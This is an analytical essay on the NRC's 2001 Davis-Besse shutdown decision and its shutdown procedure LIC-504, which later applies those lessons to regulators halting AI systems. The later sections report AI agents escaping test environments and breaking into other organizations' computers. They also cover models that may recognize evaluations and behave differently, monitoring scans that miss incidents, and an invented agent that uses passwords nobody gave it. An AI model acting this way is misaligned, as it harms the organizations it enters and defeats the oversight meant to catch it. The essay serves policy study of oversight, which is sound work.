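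The main benefit of an earlier shutdown would have been avoiding the accident risk of those seven weeks, about 1 in 1,300 according to the precursor analysis. At that probability, the risk would have outweighed the $25 million of electricity if an accident cost more than about $33 billion. On the staff's figures, an accident would have had to cost trillions of dollars.

If Exponent's study is right that the cavity formed within a few weeks, the delay mattered far more. A December shutdown might have found cracked nozzles and little else, and FirstEnergy would have caused most of its own loss by asking to run until February. That would be awkward for a company that had argued in 2001 that waiting was safe. But FirstEnergy commissioned the study to win an insurance claim, and the earlier rust is evidence against it, so the cavity probably did not form that quickly.

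### Judging the decision without the outcome

The precursor analysts soundly kept luck out of their assessment by treating the cavity that workers found as one of many that might have developed, and measuring the danger across all of them. Their analysis shows how dangerous the reactor was, but not whether the staff decided well, because it used facts that nobody at headquarters had in November 2001.

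A reviewer should judge the decision by what the staff knew on November 29, 2001, and what they could easily have learned before December 31. The outcome is still useful for deciding which questions to ask. It would be unfair to blame the staff for failing to predict a hole in the reactor head, but fair to ask whether ordinary checking would have revealed the deposits, since they were relying on the company's word that the head was clean.

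By that standard, the staff's judgment about the nozzles was defensible, because they had studied the problem for months and allowed for cracks worse than those the inspection found. It was not defensible to accept FirstEnergy's account of the head. The staff distrusted the company's inspections enough to draft an order, and Geisen had told them that the most recent tape was the worst. The 2000 tape, the condition report and its photographs were at the plant, where the NRC had inspectors, and the staff had a month before the deadline to look at them.

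## Writing guidance for the next shutdown decision

In November 2001 the NRC staff judged Davis-Besse by Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the agency had written for owners asking to change their licenses. When an owner asks for a change, the staff can refuse and leave the plant as it was. At Davis-Besse, leaving things as they were meant running a reactor that probably had a leak. GAO concluded in 2004 that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut a plant down, and asked the commissioners to write some.

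### What GAO asked for

GAO made five recommendations. Two dealt with the NRC's Lessons Learned Task Force, which had reported in September 2002. The table shows the agency's answers next to GAO's later notes, which mark all five as "Closed – Implemented".

| Recommendation | NRC's answer, May 2004 | GAO's reason for closing it |
|---|---|---|
| Shift resources to the task force's recommendations | No objection | The NRC had done so and had carried out almost all of them |
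| Track those recommendations for the long term, with someone accountable for each | Accepted | The NRC had a plan with reports to the commissioners twice a year |
| Assess the safety culture of plant owners, as an early warning of decline | Rejected | The NRC had changed its oversight program in July 2006 |
| Write guidance and a clear process for deciding when to shut a plant down | Rejected | The NRC had written an office procedure, LIC-504 |
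| Tell decision makers about the uncertainties and assumptions behind risk estimates, and how to weigh the estimates | Accepted | The NRC had issued LIC-504 and a guide on the quality of risk assessments |

In its reply to a draft of GAO's report, the NRC (2004) called its existing shutdown rules "robust". It pointed to the technical specifications, the part of a license that lists the conditions under which a plant must stop. In the rare case where information was missing or unclear, it said, the agency's most senior managers would consult the experts and decide. This was a weak answer, because GAO wanted guidance for those rare cases and the process the NRC described was much what had happened at Davis-Besse.

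Safety culture is the priority a company and its employees give to safety. The NRC argued that inspectors could judge it only subjectively, and that examining a company's organization would amount to managing the plant. GAO replied that it wanted the agency to watch for trends, not to tell companies how to organize themselves. GAO had good reason to ask, since the NRC had rated FirstEnergy a good performer while rust was clogging the plant's air filters.

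Neither rejection lasted. In August 2004 the Commission told the staff to cover safety culture more fully in their oversight of plants. Under changes made in 2006, the NRC may ask a plant owner to evaluate its own safety culture if the same weakness appears in three consecutive assessments.

Nils Diaz (2005), Meserve's successor as chairman, acknowledged to Congress that Regulatory Guide 1.174 was guidance for approving license changes. He maintained that it also suited many other decisions, but agreed that more guidance for urgent problems would be useful. He also described a firm rule that the NRC will order a shutdown if it finds an owner's performance "unacceptable", a category that covers a lack of reasonable assurance. That finding depends on inspection results and performance indicators, which were reassuring at Davis-Besse in 2001.

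### The task force and the 2003 order

The task force had concluded that the NRC, FirstEnergy and the nuclear industry all failed to follow up on relevant experience at other plants. It also found that accurate answers to Bulletin 2001-01 might have led the NRC to the damage a few months sooner. It made 51 recommendations, but GAO complained that the resulting plans did not address when to shut a plant down.

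The NRC moved faster on inspections. In March and August 2002 it sent owners two more bulletins, asking about corrosion and their plans for inspecting reactor heads. Many owners answered the August bulletin without giving a long-term plan. In February 2003 the agency issued an inspection order to every owner of a pressurized water reactor, effective immediately.

The order, the NRC's *In the Matter of* (2003), replaced the industry's ranking against Oconee 3 with a measure of each head's own exposure to heat, called effective degradation years (EDY):

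EDY = sum over all periods of [full-power years × exp(−(Q/R) × (1/T − 1/T₆₀₀))]

T is the head's absolute temperature during the period, T₆₀₀ is the absolute temperature equal to 600°F, Q is the energy needed to start a crack (50 kilocalories per mole) and R is the gas constant. A year at 600°F counts as one year. A year at 605°F, the temperature of the water leaving the Davis-Besse reactor, counts as about 1.22 years, so a plant with its head at that temperature would pass 12 EDY after a little under ten years at full power.

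| Category | Criterion | Examination of the bare head | Tests for cracks in nozzles or welds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Over 12 EDY, or cracks already found | Every refueling | Every refueling |
| Moderate | 8 to 12 EDY | At least every second refueling, and at any refueling without crack tests | At least every second refueling, and at any refueling without a head examination |
| Low | Under 8 EDY | At least every third refueling or every five years | Once within five years, then at least every fourth refueling or every seven years |

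Another clause dealt with the mistake FirstEnergy had made in 2000. If workers find boric acid deposits on a reactor head, the owner must inspect the steel beneath before restarting, whatever the source of the deposits. Under that clause, FirstEnergy could not have skipped the inspection by blaming leaky joints above the head.

The legal reasoning of the 2003 order is close to that of the order the staff dropped in 2001. The NRC again argued that inspections under the code could miss small leaks, and again relied on what inspectors had found at other plants. It did not claim to know that any particular reactor was cracked. It accepted that the owners' existing inspections gave reasonable assurance for the near term, and based the order on concerns about later years. This is good evidence that the NRC did not need absolute proof to issue an order. But the 2003 order applied at refuelings,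 when the reactors would be off anyway, so it was much easier to issue than an order to stop a running plant.

### How LIC-504 works

The NRC answered GAO's request for shutdown guidance with office instruction LIC-504. The first version, NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decision Making Process for Emergent Issues* (2005), became public in September 2005 for trial use. GAO described a December 2005 revision as final, but the NRC's change history shows that the trial lasted until February 2007. The staff revised the procedure again in 2010, 2014 and 2020. It feeds into a separate instruction on issuing safety orders, LIC-106, which the NRC approved in December 2003, before GAO reported.

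This account uses the fifth revision of the guidance, the NRC's *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues* (2020). Any member of the reactor office may propose a review, and a division director must approve it. The team needs at least one expert on the problem and one qualified risk analyst.

Before comparing any options, the team considers whether the NRC must act immediately, for example by ordering a shutdown. It may do so at once if the problem brings the core damage frequency to around 1 × 10⁻³ a year or more, or the frequency of a large early release of radiation to around 1 × 10⁻⁴. The other guidelines are qualitative:

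- serious damage to defense in depth, such as several degraded barriers
- a loss of safety margin that affects the whole plant
- an effect on public confidence in nuclear power or on the NRC's reputation
- radiation doses to workers from carrying out the action

The criteria on confidence and reputation could support either choice. An order might shake confidence in the industry, but leaving Davis-Besse running did more harm to the NRC's reputation than an order could have.

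At the low end of the risk scale, the team can stop early if the added core damage frequency is below 1 × 10⁻⁶ a year and the plant's barriers and margins are nearly intact. For problems in between, the NRC lists on a slide responses that become more forceful as the risk rises, from extra inspections and information notices through bulletins to formal analysis of new requirements. The NRC also reminds staff there to use more than the numbers.

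The team then works through seven steps, going back when it needs more information:

1. Describe the problem, the equipment it affects and the rules it may break.
2. Define the options and the criteria for accepting or rejecting each one.
3. Assess each option.
4. Combine the assessments, choose a recommendation and decide how to monitor the plant afterwards.
5. Brief the official who will make the decision.
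6. Write down the decision and the reasons for it.
7. Inform the people it affects.

The range of options the team considers in step 2 depends on which of three versions it uses. In the *simplified* version, meant to take three months, managers choose one or two options in advance and the team assesses only those. In the *standard* version, which allows nine months, the team has to consider every realistic option, and the NRC's examples include shutting the plant down immediately or by a set date. The *detailed* version takes up to a year, needs management approval and suits decisions with large uncertainties or strong outside interest. A team must always consider whether immediate action is necessary, but if it uses the simplified version, it might not compare an immediate shutdown with the alternatives.

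The main criteria are still the five principles of Regulatory Guide 1.174. The team may add others, such as how long the defect would remain, the radiation dose to workers and the burden on the owner. Changes to the NRC's mandate since 2024 could give that burden more weight.

Team members who disagree with the majority can let the group move on, but the team must then send their view to the decision maker with its recommendation. The team can also do more analysis or ask managers to settle the disagreement, and a dissenter can file a formal "nonconcurrence". The NRC warns teams about common errors of judgment such as *anchoring*, or giving too much weight to the first information received. Richard Barrett's habit of measuring FirstEnergy's offer against the two sides' opening dates is a good example.

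The staff must record the people involved, the options, the recommendation and the reasons for the final decision, even if that decision is to do nothing. The detailed version also lists the key assumptions and the factors the staff left out. The official who decides can reject the recommendation but should then explain why in some detail. The team has one month to document its answer on immediate action.

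### Does it answer GAO's objection?

GAO had asked for a process, a list of safety factors, the weight of each factor, and standards for judging the evidence. LIC-504 supplies the process and the factors.

The NRC declined to assign weights to the inputs to a decision because it considered them too different to combine by a formal method. Instead, it chose to have the staff document each input. This is reasonable, because any fixed weight for, say, a degraded barrier would be arbitrary. But the staff in 2001 had a simpler need, a rule for what to do when a plant fails some of the principles. The detailed version of the guidance has such a rule in a note under a form, which says that an acceptable option must meet all five principles. Elsewhere, though, the NRC suggests asking whether other assessments should outweigh one that does not support an option, and it describes all the forms as optional.

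LIC-504 has no standard of evidence either. It requires teams to report how confident they are in each input but doesn't specify how confident they need to be. If new information undermines the presumption that a plant is safe enough when it follows the rules, the staff "would assume the burden to prove" that the presumption fails. A cautious manager could read this as requiring absolute proof, though it doesn't. The NRC states that telling managers how to decide is outside the procedure's scope.

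In its note closing the recommendation, GAO praised the new guidelines and the emphasis on documentation but did not mention weights or standards of evidence. "Implemented" is therefore a generous description, because the NRC had done more to ensure that decisions were documented than to set a test for making them.

### Three later uses

The most recent of the three reviews concerns fuses. At Peach Bottom and FitzPatrick, some fuses were too large for their cables, so a fire in one area could overheat a cable and damage safety equipment in another. *Enforcement Guidance Memorandum 2026-001, Enforcement Discretion Not to Cite Certain Violations* (Groom, 2026) gives a deliberately pessimistic estimate meant to cover any American reactor. The staff started from the frequency of control room fires, 4.9 × 10⁻³ a year, assumed that such a fire would burn out the whole room unless someone suppressed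 it, and calculated an added core damage frequency of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

This is almost the same as the 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ the staff had calculated for Davis-Besse. Groom compared the 2026 estimate with LIC-504's threshold of 1 × 10⁻³ and concluded that no immediate action was necessary. In July 2026 the NRC gave owners a year to look for the problem and about two more refuelings to fix it, and promised not to cite them for it in the meantime. The two estimates are not equally trustworthy, however. The 2026 estimate was an upper bound, and the staff expected the real risk to be much lower. The 2001 estimate was a middle value from a wide range, and it left out corrosion.

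A review in 2021 and 2022 examined electrical explosions in high-voltage equipment. Weerakkody's *Using An Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making Process to Address High Energy Arcing Fault* compares old and new ways of calculating the risk at two plants. The new method lowered the estimated core damage frequency by 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ a year at one plant and raised it by 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year at the other. The review team recommended an information notice and no new requirements.

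The NRC faced another shutdown decision after a windstorm in August 2020 cut off outside power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa and clogged its emergency cooling water with debris, a combination that the risk models had left out. *US Nuclear Regulatory Commission Practices in Risk-Informed Evaluation of Emergent Issues* (Weerakkody and Regner, 2021) reports that, at eight representative plants, the added core damage frequency ranged from 5.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year with the backup equipment that plants installed after the Fukushima accident, and reached 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ without it. *Making Effective Decisions in Using Defense in Depth, Safety Margins, and Risk!* (Franovich) explains that the team first considered whether to order shutdowns or other protective steps, then settled on another information notice.

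None of these reviews ended in an order. Because the estimated risks were modest, this shows how high the threshold for an order is, not that the procedure is biased against orders. The NRC normally refuses a license change that adds 1 × 10⁻⁵ a year to the risk, while the figure for immediate action is a hundred times higher. A higher threshold makes sense for a temporary defect, but a problem that falls between the two figures, as Davis-Besse did, is left to the judgment of managers.

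### Davis-Besse under the procedure

Suppose the staff had entered LIC-504 on November 28, 2001, with the facts they had that day. On the numbers alone, the answer to whether they must act immediately would have been no. Their estimate of 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ a year was about a nineteenth of the threshold, and even the top of their range, 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, was about an eighth. With a 2.7 × 10⁻³ chance of core damage after a nozzle failure, the added frequency reaches 1 × 10⁻³ only if nozzles fail at this rate:

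(1 × 10⁻³) ÷ (2.7 × 10⁻³) ≈ 0.37 a year

That is about one ejected nozzle every 2.7 years. If the NRC waited for a risk that high before ordering a shutdown, it would be tolerating something its design criteria forbid.

The qualitative guidelines would probably not have changed the decision. The staff thought one of three barriers was probably degraded, while the guideline's example is several degraded barriers. A probable leak would not have settled whether to order a shutdown either, because LIC-504 treats possible violations largely as a question of how soon the owner must fix them. The staff's Catch-22 over the license's ban on leaks would have remained.

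The later estimate that included the cavity, the sump and the pumps was 6 × 10⁻³ for the year, six times the threshold. With that figure, the procedure would have pointed to an immediate shutdown. The outcome therefore depended mostly on step 1, describing the problem correctly. LIC-504 lets the team ask the regional office about conditions at the plant, and asking for the 2000 videotape or the photographs of rust could have changed the analysis. But regional managers may decline to take part, and the procedure would not have directed the team to those records.

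At step 2, the simplified version would have suited managers with a December deadline. It would also have repeated the choice the associate director gave the staff, between FirstEnergy's offer and the order. The standard version would have included more options. The figures below use the staff's annual rates from November 28, without credit for the company's compensatory measures.

| Shutdown | Further days of running | Chance of losing a nozzle | Added chance of core damage |
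|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 | None | None |
| December 31 | 33 | 1 in 550 | 1 in 205,000 |
| February 16 | 80 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 84,000 |
| March 30 | 122 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 55,000 |

The staff counted risk only from December 31, which left out the risk of operating in the weeks before. Compared with an immediate shutdown, the draft order also adds risk, about two-fifths as much as the company's offer. The column on losing a nozzle matters more here, because the NRC advises teams that when a pressure boundary is actively deteriorating, the probability of a loss-of-coolant accident over the period may make more sense than an annual frequency. The NRC has set no limit for that probability, so the staff would still have had to decide whether 1 in 230 was acceptable.

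Step 3 could most easily have changed the result, given the facts the staff already had. In their own November 30 assessment, the plant did badly on every principle except added risk, on which they gave no verdict. The strict rule in the detailed version would have made both February 16 and December 31 unacceptable, leaving only an immediate shutdown, which managers had already called punitive. Managers would more likely have treated the form as optional, or argued that a few weeks of possible violation were tolerable while the company prepared to inspect.

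The team would also have had to explain how FirstEnergy's commitments entered the risk calculation, which might have exposed the misunderstanding about the dedicated operator before the NRC accepted the offer. At steps 4 and 5, the recommendation to Collins could have included the view of the three people who preferred the order, without requiring them to file a formal dissent. They would have judged whether the option met each principle, rather than whether a nozzle was likely to come off by February.

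Collins probably would still have chosen February 16 on the evidence he had, but he would have had to record why he no longer held the position he had signed on November 21. The team's reasons for not requiring immediate action would have been due by December 28, 2001, nearly a year before the NRC sent FirstEnergy its reasons and more than two months before anyone saw the cavity.

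## Using the case to judge decisions on halting AI systems

The NRC had regulated reactors for more than 25 years when it considered shutting down Davis-Besse. Most of the authorities that can now stop an AI system are new to the job, and they have weaker evidence about the hazard. The NRC staff's decisions about the deadline, the proof, the company's offer, the cost and the record are still useful for judging what these authorities do.

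### The powers in force

The EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024 and is applying in stages, contains the broadest of these powers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots and software agents. National market surveillance authorities do most of the other enforcement under EU product safety rules, according to the law firm Orrick (2024).

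The European Commission's *Article 93* gives the clause on halts, which lets the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about large-scale harm in the EU. The Act attaches no such condition to a recall. Like section 2.202, which governed the NRC's orders, it leaves officials to decide how much evidence justifies the strongest measure. A developer would surely argue that a recall needs at least as much evidence as a milder request.

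The clause calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses one risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission. The Commission also describes informal "compliance dialogues" with developers as its preferred first step, much as the NRC preferred agreements to orders.

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that when a developer offers commitments during a formal dialogue, the Commission can make them legally binding. FirstEnergy made its commitments in a letter that did not change its license, so the EU law is better designed on this point. But the Commission can close the case in the same decision that makes the commitments binding, and Article 93 does not require it to check first that they work.

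National authorities have a stricter timetable under Article 79 of the Act. An authority that finds a system risky and in breach of the rules must give the operator at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator does nothing, the authority can ban the system from the national market. This limit has no more scientific basis than the NRC's December 31 deadline, but officials do not have to defend it in each case because the law sets it. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous, which is close to the NRC's "special circumstance".

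These national powers will not matter much for some time, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

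| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the rules for general-purpose models; enforcement of the bans on harmful practices and of the transparency rules also starts |
| August 10, 2026 | Detailed rules on how the Commission evaluates models and opens and closes proceedings |
| December 2, 2026 | A ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent |
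| December 2, 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

Staffing is thin, with 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

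So far the AI Office has used only its mildest power, the formal request for information. It sent its first requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, received such requests after their agents broke into other organizations' computers. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three organizations. Both developers had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, as the NRC staff had judged FirstEnergy's first replies.

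European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on September 11 that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). On October 9 the Commission held a special meeting of its scientific panel about models escaping control. By early December the Commission had announced no restriction or recall.

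The Commission may not have the power to act on the incidents at all. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and the lawyers Constantin cites argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. If they are right, the Commission could recall a model from the public but could not stop the kind of test in which the break-ins happened.

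### Three halts

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that driverless cars need, so it can stop a fleet much as the NRC can stop a reactor. On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, effective immediately. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

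As its second reason, the DMV said Cruise had shown officials footage that ended when the car first stopped. Cruise replied that it had shown the full video. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that its employees had tried to play the full video over a bad connection and had not mentioned the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted, in a deferred prosecution agreement, to filing a false report with federal regulators.

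David Geisen showed the NRC the Davis-Besse tapes much as Cruise showed the California DMV its crash video, and the parallel is obvious, but the regulators behaved differently. When another agency mentioned that the Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, the DMV asked Cruise for the complete video and had it by October 13, 2023. Allen Hiser of the NRC did not see how much boric acid the Davis-Besse tapes showed until 2002.

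The DMV set no end date for Cruise's suspension. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and a California State Assembly paper still lists Cruise as having lost both permits. Days of lost revenue can therefore be a poor measure of the harm a halt does to a company, which supports the NRC engineer's worry about giving FirstEnergy a "black eye".

The DMV's action against Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was narrower. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. Waymo could still operate on city streets, and on freeways with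 a trained specialist behind the wheel.

Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the California DMV called Waymo's driverless freeway trips an "imminent hazard to public safety". Nobody had been hurt and no car had collided with anything. A DMV spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the incursions had continued after the DMV imposed restrictions and Waymo took corrective steps over similar incidents in May. The DMV had better evidence than the NRC staff had about FirstEnergy's commitments, because it had seen an earlier fix fail.

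The DMV also avoided the problem of the arbitrary date. The bar lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the fault, and the DMV has given no timetable. This puts the burden of proof on the company, but a company cannot plan around an open-ended condition, and an agency that is slow to judge the evidence bears no consequences for the delay. A rule that California DMV (2025) proposed for heavy trucks would also put the burden on the manufacturer, which would have to supply evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk and explain why the evidence supports that claim. The department could ask for more.

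The department gave reporters only safety reasons and did not mention Waymo's losses or riders. It took six days to make the order public. Sierra Daily News describes a still narrower tool in California's new rules, which let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars during an incident.

The third case involves the chatbot DeepSeek. On January 28, 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected and where they kept it. The companies answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient. On January 30 it ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, effective immediately, and opened an investigation.

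The Garante had not shown that DeepSeek had misused anybody's data, and it did not need to, because EU data protection law requires a company to be able to demonstrate that it complies. Missing information therefore counts against the company. Steven Long wanted the NRC to treat the Davis-Besse order the same way. The DeepSeek case shows that this approach can work when the law clearly assigns the burden of proof. It is weaker evidence about dangerous capabilities, which data protection law was not written to address.

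In each case the authority had something definite to act on: an injured pedestrian, cars in a construction zone, or a refusal to answer. The NRC staff had to infer a hidden defect from what inspectors had found at other plants. None of the three halts is evidence that an authority would stop an AI system on such indirect evidence.

### Relying on the developer's evidence

Most assessments of the most capable AI models rely on indirect evidence, usually supplied by the developer. Anthropic publishes reports on why it considers the risk from its Claude models acceptable. The second, published in August 2026, is 186 pages long. In it, the company raised its risk rating for misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

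Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the argument about misalignment into claims, somewhat as a nuclear engineer breaks an accident into steps. It gives most of the probabilities in words. Models are "unlikely" to have strong hidden abilities. Severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior everywhere is "very unlikely". If a model did have it, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends mostly on the second claim, because the company has only modest confidence in the safeguards. The wording also has the same weakness as the NRC staff's unanimous vote, in which nobody defined "unlikely".

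METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less credit to the safeguards and the training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk.

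This review is the closest AI counterpart to the NRC's position in November 2001, when the staff thought an accident improbable but could not confirm the condition of the equipment. Unlike the NRC, though, METR has no power to stop the models, so its review is not a decision to let them keep running. The conclusion that the risk is low because the models are limited also holds only for a limited time, just as the 1996 inspection could support FirstEnergy's crack calculation only for a limited time. The risk has to be assessed again for each more capable model.

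The review was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing. Access to the internal version changed METR's assessment, because examples missing from the public version led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR's judgment also changed when it had more access. Early in 2026, its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic shared extensive internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published that November. METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

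A developer's evidence can be incomplete even if nobody is hiding anything. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic searched for break-ins by its models. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

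FirstEnergy never searched its own records in a comparable way before it wrote to the NRC. But Anthropic found the gap only because an outsider had asked for the files. The NRC staff could likewise have asked for the 2000 videotape in November 2001.

Anthropic announced changes to its practices on August 31 in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before it had finished analyzing the incidents. A company should fix an obvious fault quickly, but if a developer offers such changes to an authority in place of a restriction, the authority should ask which of the known incidents the changes would have prevented. Nobody at the NRC asked the equivalent question about FirstEnergy's dedicated operator until after the agency had accepted the offer.

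In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR lasting, employee-like access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people have close social ties to the companies, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The last objection is the strongest, because a company cannot withdraw the NRC's authority. But at Davis-Besse, inspectors with full legal backing saw photographs of the rust and missed what it meant. Embedded evaluators will need both the right to be there and someone outside the company who knows what to ask them.

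### A hypothetical decision

The company, the authority and the figures in this example are invented. A company sells an AI agent that carries out two million long tasks a day on customers' computers. On June 1 it tells the authority that it has scanned the records of the last 30 days, or 60 million tasks. In four of them, the agent entered another organization's system with a password nobody had given it. Nobody was harmed. The company will have a corrected version in 42 days, on July 13, and wants to keep selling the agent until then.

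**Risk of waiting.** The authority estimates how many serious harms to expect during the wait:

expected harms = (cases found ÷ share of cases the scan catches) × (42 ÷ 30) × chance that a case does serious harm

Experts think the scan catches between 10 and 80 percent of break-ins, so the agent broke in between 5 and 40 times in 30 days. They put the chance that a break-in does serious harm, such as shutting down a hospital's records, at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20.

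| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins in 42 days | 7 | 20 | 56 |
| Chance that each does serious harm | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 140 | 1 in 20 |
| Expected serious harms | 0.007 | 0.14 | 2.8 |

The high estimate is 400 times the low one. If every doubling within each range is equally likely, the average is 0.30, about twice the middle value. The authority uses the average, as the NRC staff should have done with their own range.

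Before it hears any offer, the authority sets a limit of 0.1 expected serious harms for the whole wait and requires the company to prove that the risk is below it. At 0.30 expected harms, the company can't meet that standard of proof, so the authority can act without proving that the agent will hurt anyone.

The company offers to have a person approve each use of a password. The authority replays the four known cases with this measure switched on, and the measure blocks three of them. Laplace's rule, which gave the odds of a leak at Davis-Besse, puts the chance that it would block the next case at (3 + 1) ÷ (4 + 2), or two-thirds. That lowers the expected harms to 0.10, almost exactly at the limit, so a negotiator would be tempted to accept the offer.

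The result depends heavily on how well the scan works. The company can measure this in five days by planting fake break-ins in the records and counting how many the scan finds. With the approval measure in place, the company meets the limit if the scan catches at least 23 percent of cases. The first deadline is therefore June 6, when the test result is due. July 13 is only the date that suits the company's engineers, as February 16 suited FirstEnergy's fuel supplier.

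The authority now needs a measure for the five-day wait. Switching off the agent's use of passwords would stop about 10 percent of tasks, and all four break-ins involved that feature. Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 chance that the next break-in would too, so switching it off would reduce the expected harms for the full wait to 0.05. Halting the whole agent would reduce them to zero. Both options meet the limit, so the authority compares their costs. If a task is worth $2 to a customer, five days without passwords cost $2 million and five days without the agent cost $20 million, so the authority switches off only the use of passwords.

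On June 1 the authority writes down the limit, the ranges, who supplied them, any dissent, and what it will do for each possible test result. This record makes it difficult to change the question between votes, as the NRC's associate director did. On June 6 the authority learns that the scan caught 60 of 200 planted cases, or 30 percent. The expected harms with the approval measure are 0.08, so the authority accepts the offer and restores the feature.

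The weakest estimate is the chance that a break-in does serious harm. Its range is 50-fold, compared with 8-fold for the scan, and no five-day test would narrow it much. If the true figure were 1 in 20, the expected number of harms would be 0.31, and accepting the offer would have been a mistake. A later reviewer could at least see from the record which guess was wrong.

### Where the comparison breaks down

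The NRC staff and FirstEnergy nearly agreed on what would happen after a nozzle broke, because engineers had studied that kind of accident for decades. AI developers and regulators have no comparable agreed model. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that even within Anthropic's report, only the argument about misalignment is formal, while the arguments about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons are less formal.

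Some researchers want to build such models with the nuclear industry's methods. In 2025, Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI that draws on nuclear power and aerospace. But Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that the International Atomic Energy Agency may not be the best model for regulating AI. His doubts are about international inspections, but a similar doubt applies to risk estimates. Engineers can estimate a pump's failure rate from thousands of similar pumps, while each new AI model differs from the last in ways that its developers discover only by testing.

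Anthropic acknowledges, as limits of its argument, that models may recognize evaluations more often than it believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they grow. A cracked nozzle is the same during an ultrasound scan as at any other time, but a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. The NRC could therefore trust a thorough inspection in a way that AI evaluators cannot trust their tests.

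However, an evaluator can usually test a copy of a model while customers go on using it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI without needing to take them out of service. The NRC's Catch-22, that only a shutdown could provide the proof needed to order one, therefore seldom arises with AI models. Compared with a reactor, it is harder to justify halting a model merely to inspect it, and also harder to justify deciding without an inspection.

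The cases also differ in scale. The cracks at Davis-Besse were in one reactor among many, whereas every copy of an AI model has the same flaw, and a recall takes the model away from all its users at once. The harm from waiting and the harm from halting both grow with the number of users, so wide use calls for more analysis but does not by itself favor halting or waiting.

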